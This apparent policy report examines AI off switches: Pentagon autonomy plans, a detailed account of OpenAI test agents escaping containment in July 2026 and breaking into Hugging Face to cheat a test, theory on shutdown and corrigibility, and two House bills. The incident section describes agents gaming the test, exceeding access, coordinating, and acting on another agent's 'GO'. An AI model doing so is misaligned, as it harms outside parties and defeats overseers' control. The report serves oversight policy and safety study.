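The administration argues that earlier governments buried military AI in bureaucracy while rivals fielded autonomous weapons with little concern for human oversight. Slow approval does harm that rarely appears in an accident report, such as the deaths of soldiers when a drone that could have gone in their place was still awaiting approval. The same reasoning was applied to purchasing in October, when Hegseth ordered faster buying of defenses against drones. A spokesperson said the responsible task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat," as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*.

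The CSIS paper makes a stronger version of the case. Russia is using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and the paper argues that the United States can't match this by deliberating. It recommends experimenting now in American exercises and systematically studying how the systems behave and where they fail. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. The yearly review is a reasonable response to that.

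These are good arguments for faster purchasing and more frequent testing, but weaker ones for less testing. The Army learned about Patriot's modes and interference during a war, with allies in the air, and an exercise would have been a much safer place to learn. Crews who practice stopping a weapon in exercises would also be better prepared to do it in the one minute they may have.

Speed also reduces the number of people available to stop a weapon. CSIS reports that a single small attack drone in Ukraine typically needs a team of three to six people, and that software is the only way to reduce this number. If one operator supervised 50 drones, each requiring one decision a minute, the operator would have 1.2 seconds for each decision. That is too little time for a meaningful veto over each attack, so the useful control would be one that stops all 50 drones at once.

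### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and other robotic weapons in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A four-star officer would lead it. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to address purchasing that can't keep pace with technology. It would become the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026), and each service would set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

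The plan is still at an early stage. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November told officials to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. Congress must authorize a new combatant command. If it doesn't, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. Either way, the scale could be large. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much.

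The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons quickly. The mission statement quoted in Vincent's report doesn't include stopping them. A single headquarters could still make that easier by requiring the same stop command on every drone, keeping a list of which units have which software, and grounding all drones with a faulty version at once. The commanders who use the drones in a region would presumably still decide when to stop them in battle, but the Pentagon has not explained how they and the headquarters would divide that authority.

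## The OpenAI models that left their test environment in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet from an environment designed to keep them off it, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do either. OpenAI noticed eleven days after they got out. The systems weren't military, but OpenAI supplies the Pentagon. Dario Amodei cited the incident in the essay he published on the day of Luna's interview. The incident is probably the best-documented case so far of people having to stop AI agents that were doing harm.

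The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' models to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, did some. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for a way to cheat and guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers.

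### From the first signs to the last shutdown

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's report. The time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The 12 July entry comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

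| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI sees it |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
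| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Most of the agents involved stop at the same moment |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action at Hugging Face, which has cut off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who did it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert goes off at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
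| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the research model |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits monitoring software that uses a language model to sort real warnings from noise. The agents were inside for about 58 hours, from early Saturday until their last recovered action on Monday afternoon. Several of the company's alarms went off during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

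OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public notice. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that OpenAI's systems had also appeared in its own investigation.

The agents stopped in stages. About 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages, although each was supposed to work alone, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended most of them on 12 July, because so many stopped at once with no sign of running out of budget. The agents coordinating the attack were among those that stopped, but the attack continued on a smaller scale. In noze's count, recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

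Hugging Face then locked out the rest, which protected its systems but left the agents running. One agent got an error message, attributed it to an overloaded service and planned to wait until the service recovered. OpenAI had to end the runs and began doing so on 19 July. By the next day it had blocked new ones.

Shutting down the research model took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped training and inference for the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it found another version still running, with little traffic. OpenAI had missed that version for six days even though it had built the models and owned the records. The Pentagon would probably find such a search harder because it has no finished public inventory of its AI.

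### How much a faster switch would have helped

The agents had been on the internet for about eleven and a half days when the alert went off on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping them five hours and 34 minutes later. An instant off switch, pressed at the moment of the alert, would have shortened the time from escape to stop by about 2%. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert, so the switch would not have prevented any of it.

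It would have spared OpenAI much of the harm, though. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the keys to other systems, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most of that time probably went to investigating the alert rather than stopping the runs, but the exact split is unclear.

To protect Hugging Face, someone had to act between 8 July and the early hours of 11 July, a little over three days. Even a shutdown procedure that took half a day would have been fast enough, but no one at OpenAI knew during that time that there was anything to stop.

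OpenAI had missed better chances to intervene before that. On 27 June its staff correctly traced an alert to agents in ExploitGym that were exchanging messages and probing the network, but they saw no need to stop the run, though they could have. On 5 July the company took the affected service offline and rebuilt it, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. The leaders handling that response did not know about the agents' messages or understand what they meant, although another team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The delay came partly from slow detection and partly from the time it took for one team's observations to reach the people who could order a stop.

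OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, describes software that now reads the written reasoning of the most capable models during training and tests, and alerts staff to dangerous behavior. Under the new rules, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the default was the opposite, and the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

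OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but the company had made its monitors better at finding this kind of behavior while investigating it, and the next incident may look different.

The new rules still allow about an hour between the software flagging something and staff making a judgment. The technical report sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of the flag, and staff then have another 30 minutes to judge it. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took about 320 recovered actions an hour. At that rate, they would take about 320 actions before staff made a judgment and about 27 more during a five-minute shutdown.

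OpenAI wants to shorten this by taking people out of the decision. It is building tools that would end a test if nobody answers an alert, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. That suits a test, where a false alarm wastes some computing time, but shutting down an air-defense system by mistake could leave troops exposed. The Pentagon could therefore copy the rule much more safely for research and office agents than for weapons.

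A post-mortem for security chiefs calls for every agent to have a named human owner and for someone to be given shutdown authority in advance, according to one of its authors, writing for the training organization SANS. This takes little effort, and it would have helped on 27 June if the person with that authority had also known what the team in May had seen.

### The damage and the cleanup

The damage was fairly small for such a deep intrusion. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to have held test problems and solutions, according to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier quotes. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI's customers lost no data. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the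 agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

The harm was limited mainly because the agents were looking for ways to pass a test. People's ability to stop them had little to do with it. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far worse in those 58 hours.

The cleanup took both companies weeks. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuilt the compromised cluster. Ending a run had not removed the material it left behind, and on 19 July agents running a different model found some from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI also paused a stage of training on its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

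Hugging Face's investigation is relevant to Luna's remark that only AI can fight AI. AI agents helped its staff reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would normally take days. The staff first tried leading hosted models, which refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. The Pentagon could keep one model on separate machines so that investigators had the same help while its other AI was off, and could test it beforehand on the material that the hosted models refused.

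### Other companies and the White House

In early August, Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A contractor's configuration mistake had given the model, Muse Spark 1.1, internet access, and it made unauthorized changes to an outside service. Three such disclosures in a short time suggest a weakness in how the industry tests its models, more than carelessness at one laboratory.

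Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the federal law against computer intrusion, and compared the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped. He added that the same attack by a Chinese model would have caused an international crisis. Prosecutors would probably struggle to prove intent, because nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack.

The government's main response was a voluntary scheme for testing models. Officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August to discuss it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Developers would give the government early access to models with advanced cyber skills. Semafor reported that the government wanted access to the most powerful ones 30 days before release. The standards are classified, and the White House announced no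 agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers criticized the approach as "ad-hoc", and two members of the House had already responded to the incident with a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

A review before release would not have prevented the July break-in. The model that did most of it was never going to be released, and the break-in happened during the kind of test that the scheme would encourage. The Pentagon could still use the review to learn what a model can do before installing it, which would help it decide how much access to give the model.

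### Would an AI system accept being stopped?

OpenAI's report does not describe any agent trying to stop responders from ending its run on 19 July. But some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so operators cannot assume a model will cooperate. Researchers had studied the problem in theory for about a decade.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, then all at Berkeley, asked when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their model, a machine is designed to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is, so it doesn't know whether an action it is considering would help. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

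Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting regardless is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the person knows which case it is, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The machine does best by leaving the choice to the person. If U is the action's value, acting is worth the average of U. Waiting for a well-informed person to decide is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. The off switch is useful to the machine because the person's decision reflects information the machine lacks.

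But people make mistakes. Suppose the person chooses wrongly 30% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Good actions that go ahead then add 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.2, and bad ones subtract 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 2.4, so waiting yields 1.8. That still beats the other two options. If the person is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the machine would do better to switch itself off than to ask.

A machine's confidence matters just as much, as the same calculation shows when the probability of the good outcome changes.

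| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

If a machine is certain of the +10, its expected payoff is 7 from deferring to the fallible person and 10 from acting, so it has a reason not to defer. With this person, acting becomes the better choice once the machine is about 82% confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. An overconfident machine therefore has the same reason to ignore its operator as one that does know better, and the operator can't tell the two apart from the outside.

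Designers can therefore aim to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and treat an order to stop as evidence of what they want. The Pentagon also has a reason to train its operators well, since a person who errs 5% of the time is worth deferring to until the machine's confidence reaches about 97%.

The July incident shows a weakness in the model's biggest assumption, that the machine is trying to do what is best for the person. Some of OpenAI's agents recognized that they were probably going beyond what anyone wanted. In its written reasoning, one called its action "arguably unauthorized" but justified continuing by the goal of finding a solution. Being uncertain about what people want does not make a system defer to them if training has rewarded it for finishing the task regardless.

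### Why obedience is hard to specify

Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky took up that harder case in *Corrigibility* (2015). They tried to design a shutdown button for a system whose designers may have given it the wrong goal. They wanted the system to stop when someone pressed the button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. It should also keep the button working and make sure that any system it builds obeys the button too.

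Scoring shutdown as one more outcome doesn't work well, whatever the score. Suppose the system scores 10 for finishing the task and 0 for being shut down, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Its expected score is 8 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables the button, so it does better by disabling it. If the designers raise the score for shutdown to 15, the system does better by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

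They could instead set the two values equal, so that the system gains nothing by interfering. But then it also has no reason to look after the button. If repairing a broken button would reduce the value it receives by 0.1, it won't make the repair. It also has no reason to build the button into the programs it creates. The paper examines more careful versions of this idea and finds none that meets all the requirements.

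The weakness matters in practice when agents start other programs or hand work to other agents. An agent could obey an order to stop but leave a dozen helpers running because they never received the order. This is another reason stopping agents involves finding their programs and withdrawing their permissions.

Both papers describe idealized machines that assign a number to every outcome and pick the one with the highest number. Today's language models have no such values written into them, and their behavior can change a great deal with their instructions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT service. A fixed goal like those the papers assume would not vary that way. The off-switch game also covers a single decision with no deadline, whereas a Patriot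 crew has about a minute to decide and OpenAI's staff faced hundreds of agents at once. The papers are more useful for showing how a plausible design can go wrong than for predicting what a particular model will do.

### Company rules on accepting shutdown

AI companies now state that their models should accept being stopped. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, contains the plainest statement of this. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal. The second requirement prohibits almost exactly what OpenAI's agents did. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and expected a revised version to guide its development from 2027.

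In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine the ability of those responsible for it to correct, retrain or shut it down, though Claude may object openly. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, forbids models from making it their own goal to evade shutdown. Since July, OpenAI has also been expanding training that rewards a model for recognizing a broken or impossible task and then asking for help or stopping safely. This training addresses the problem closer to its cause, because the agents in July rarely gave up.

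The companies still have to show that training achieves these aims under pressure. A rule that a model must accept shutdown also doesn't specify whose order counts. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and went ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions. A model that can mistake another agent's permission for its operator's could also misjudge who sent an order to stop, and either obey an intruder or ignore a commander. The Pentagon would be safer building its off switch into the permissions and computers that the model depends on, so that it works whether or not the model accepts the order.

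## The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would require large AI companies to keep a working off switch and let the secretary of homeland security order a company to use it. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Luna made her demand seven weeks after the bill was introduced. The two proposals overlap less than their wording suggests, because Luna wants the Pentagon to be able to shut off its own AI, while the bill puts the duty on companies and gives the power to order a shutdown to a civilian department.

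### Which companies and models

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that operate a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. A company, together with its affiliates, must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices.

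At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour per AI chip, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about five and a half months. If cloud prices later halve, the same training run costs $50 million, and the bill may no longer cover the model. The bill addresses this by requiring the secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

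OpenAI and Google surely meet the revenue test. Palantir might, because Maven incorporates other companies' models, but someone would have to work out how much of Palantir's revenue comes from those models. A developer that only publishes its weights for download probably falls outside the bill, and it couldn't stop other people's copies anyway. That gap may be deliberate. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reproduces an August CNBC interview in which Lieu said the bill was urgent because of what "advanced closed-weight models" were already doing.

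The Pentagon itself does not appear to be covered. It provides AI to its own people and earns no revenue from it.

### Four abilities and some milder measures

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that deals with cyberattacks, would have 90 days to write the rules. These would require each company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

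1. Stop inference.
2. End users' access.
3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the secretary considers risky.
4. Shut the system down.

The bill doesn't define shutting down, so it is unclear what that adds to stopping inference. It plausibly also covers stopping the programs around the model, because the bill's definition of an AI system includes software and tools that operate autonomously by using AI. The customer would still have to withdraw any passwords it gave to an agent.

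CISA must also consider requiring a range of responses matched to the danger. A company might slow the model's inference, limit access or computing power, disable one capability, or suspend the model. If 1,000 agents each act once every 10 seconds, slowing them to a tenth of their speed cuts their total from 6,000 actions a minute to 600. This gives people time to think, but it slows useful work as much as harmful work.

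The same list includes moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. Luna's quoted remarks include no such fallback, and it may be the most valuable idea in the bill for a military user. But the bill only requires CISA to consider it. To provide it, a company would have to keep the earlier version tested and have enough spare computers to run it, and it would probably resist paying for machines that mostly sit idle.

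In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) describes the scheme as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." The bill is looser than that, because although an order must be proportionate to the incident, the secretary may order a shutdown without trying restrictions first.

### From an incident to the appeals court

An order would go through these steps:

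1. A covered incident occurs. The bill lists four kinds: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage; concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms; and loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

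2. The company reports the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The secretary may act earlier on information from elsewhere.

3. The secretary, acting through CISA's director, consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred. Neither of them has a veto.

4. The secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which can include any of the four abilities.

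5. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the weights and the records of the system's activity, tells users about the order and its likely effect on them where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.

6. CISA checks this by an audit, an inspection or other forensic work. The secretary sends Congress a report.

7. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

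A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait a week for an answer while its product stayed off. The bill doesn't set an end date for an order or list conditions for lifting one, which seems like an oversight in a law about emergencies. The requirement to preserve the weights is sensible, though, because it lets investigators study the model and lets the company restore it if the secretary was wrong.

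The secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. Under the bill, such a risk is a reason for companies to have milder measures ready, but the secretary can't issue an order on that basis alone. However, three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. Arguably, an incident has occurred if an agent hides one action from its monitoring software, or ignores an instruction and gives a customer an unauthorized refund. In such cases, the duty to act in proportion would have to restrain the secretary.

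Fifteen days is also a long time to allow for a report. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so the rule would have required a report by 4 August, six days after the company shut down the last version it found of the research model.

The maximum penalty is $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations. Both exceed the roughly $1.4 million a day that a company barely meeting the revenue test earns from the technology. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, $20 million is about 15% of a day's revenue. The secretary can impose a penalty only after notice and a chance for a hearing, but can also ask the attorney general to go to court. For the larger company, disobeying a judge would probably be more serious than paying the penalty.

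A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is a large loophole because, read literally, it protects a company whose off switch didn't work when the secretary ordered its use. The grace period is reasonable for an ordinary reporting error, but CISA would need to test the switches in advance, which the bill doesn't explicitly require.

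### Whether the July break-in would count

Under the bill, an occurrence counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to find a system's faults. The exclusion is awkward for the sponsors because OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so that break-in might not count.

The better reading is probably that the break-in would count. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The exclusion is presumably meant to let companies provoke bad behavior in a laboratory without reporting every instance, not to cover attacks on outsiders. But the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing." A company's lawyers could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test, because they were still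 working on its tasks in runs the company had started.

A second difficulty, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the research model. The bill's text is less clear. A company must offer the technology to others to be covered, but whether a system is covered depends only on what its computing cost. The bill could therefore be read to require a company that sells one large model to be able to stop all its large models, including unreleased ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part in the attack, so at least one of the models involved would qualify.

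The sponsors' other example fits worse. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the Commerce Department's action in June against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit security flaws. The department then restricted foreigners' access under export law. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

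Lieu cited this episode to argue that Washington had to improvise with a trade law because it had no better tool, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He is right that the result was much broader than the order. But finding a hole in a model's safeguards isn't one of the four kinds of incident, so the secretary would have had to wait until somebody exploited it, and perhaps longer, since a model that helps a criminal may be doing exactly what its user intends. Congress could fix both problems fairly easily by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment and by allowing a short order on evidence of imminent danger.

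### What the bill would do for the Pentagon

The bill would give the homeland security secretary, not commanders or Hegseth, the power to order a company to stop its model. The Pentagon would benefit indirectly, because a supplier that has built the means to stop inference or suspend one group of accounts can also use them at a customer's request. The Pentagon would still need a contract that requires the supplier to do so.

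The bill does not exempt defense. Suppose commercial customers' agents, running on a widely used model, start damaging electricity networks, and the secretary orders inference to stop everywhere. If Maven uses the same hosted model, its users lose it too. The secretary must consult the director of national intelligence but not the Pentagon. The company has to tell users about the order only where practicable, possibly after it has taken effect, so an analyst might lose the model without warning while planning a strike.

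The secretary could avoid this by suspending particular accounts and leaving the military's alone, and someone at the White House would probably call the Pentagon first. Exempting the military entirely would be a poor solution, because it would keep a faulty model running where its mistakes can kill people. It would be better to add the Pentagon to the officials the secretary must consult and have it prepare its own backup.

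Once Anthropic had delivered Claude to the Pentagon for use on isolated military computers, it could not shut the model down. The bill requires a company to be able to stop inference of its technology, and it does not distinguish between copies the company runs and copies it has handed over. Unless CISA's rules accepted a switch controlled by the customer, Anthropic's arrangement might have violated the law. An order from Homeland Security would presumably count as the approval that NSPM-11 requires before a supplier disables a military system. If the two conflicted, an act of Congress would prevail over a presidential memorandum.

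The bill doesn't require that AI systems can be shut off immediately. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that they would have to be capable of being "immediately powered off," which is close to the strongest reading of Luna's words, but the text sets no such standard. Its phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to preserving records, notifying users and confirming compliance. A company can't confirm a shutdown before completing it, so the phrase also puts some indirect pressure on the company to act quickly, but doesn't specify whether that means ten minutes or ten days. CISA could set a time limit in its rules. An hour might be enough for an office chatbot, but the bill's process of consultation and orders is far too slow for a weapon about to fire.

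### Supporters and critics

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supported the bill and compared it to brakes, which let people drive fast. He predicted that developers able to monitor and stop their agents would win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, companies have a reason to build the switch even without the law, which would mainly affect careless companies. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, also supported the bill, citing controlled tests in which advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. Connor Leahy of ControlAI backed it too, but said that dealing with the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI would take more.

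Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favored requiring companies to be able to stop their systems. That is little evidence of how voters feel about a homeland security secretary giving the order.

That power worries critics. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) raised the possibility of a government takeover under a headline about officials shutting down AI "on a whim." That phrase exaggerates what the bill allows, since the secretary must find that a specific incident occurred, consult two other officials, act in proportion and answer to a court. But the definition of loss of control is broad, the order takes effect before any judge sees it, and it has no end date. A federal judge also ruled in August that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. An administration willing to do that could find a covered incident at a company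 it disliked. The appeals court that would review the order deferred to the Pentagon on Anthropic in September.

An expiry date would answer much of this criticism without weakening the power in a real emergency, because if a model is still dangerous after 45 days, the secretary should easily be able to explain why.

### Foreign governments and an American switch

"Kill switch" already had a negative meaning in diplomacy before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented proposals meant in part to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (Chavez, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, 2026). Fear of such a switch grew that month when American export controls cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models.

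Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded in a 16 July cable obtained by Reuters. The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026) reports that he told diplomats to counter the idea that Washington can remotely disable American technology abroad. The talking points went to embassies worldwide, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Asked about the cable, the State Department referred reporters to an article in which Jacob Helberg, one of its under secretaries, criticized "autarkist measures" by countries that push American technology aside in favor of their own.

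A week after the cable, the bill's sponsors proposed giving a cabinet member nearly the same power that Rubio wanted diplomats to play down. The bill does not protect foreign customers. If an American company stops inference everywhere, a hospital in Lyon loses the model at the same time as one in Ohio, but the Lyon hospital has no representative in Congress.

The bill might still reassure allies a little. Chavez argues that Washington can't promise never to cut off their access, but can set clear rules for doing so and eventually write them into law. The bill's list of incidents and right of appeal are better than a surprise export order. However, only the company can appeal, and the bill does not repeal the export powers that caused the trouble in June. European governments worry about Washington much as the Pentagon worried about Anthropic, and a promise from the other side does not entirely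 remove the worry in either case.

### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day. Most of it concerns safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, but it also contains an emergency power, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes in detail.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
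|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Grounds | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Unreleased models | Unclear | Covered, including internal use |
| Length of an order | No limit set | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, renewable |
| Duty to build an off switch | Yes | None in the summary |
| Highest daily penalty | $20 million | $10 million per violation |

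The FRONTIER Act has the better emergency power. The commerce secretary could act before any harm occurred, including against a research model like the one in the July break-in. The secretary would have to state the conditions for ending each order and justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one. However, the threshold is high, since a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An order to suspend a model is also of little use if the company lacks the technical means to obey, which is the problem Lieu and Moran address.

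The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials may raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models below the threshold, the act will not cover them until Congress amends it.

The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes danger from the "lawful activity of the Federal Government," so the commerce secretary apparently couldn't suspend a model just because the Pentagon was lawfully using it for something dangerous. An order issued for another reason could still interrupt the Pentagon's service.

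Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. That would remove part of the homeland security secretary's new power in the cases where it mattered most. The Pentagon could presumably still stop using a model for that reason, since a customer who stops using a product isn't restricting its developer, but the legislation should say so explicitly.

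Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsors the act, hoped to add explicit guidelines in September on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. He said the bill assumed containment without prescribing it. Good containment would have helped more in July than any off switch, because OpenAI noticed the escape so late.

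Detailed rules might become outdated, though. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, praises it for not writing current technical standards into law. A requirement that outsiders regularly try to break out of the test environment would probably stay useful longer than a list of approved network settings, and it would fit the bill's reliance on independent auditors.

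The bill's effect on state laws drew more opposition. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson's organization, ARI, objected that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one.

### Where the bills stood in December

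Neither bill has passed the House. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and by the end of November no new text had been published since Trahan's outline.

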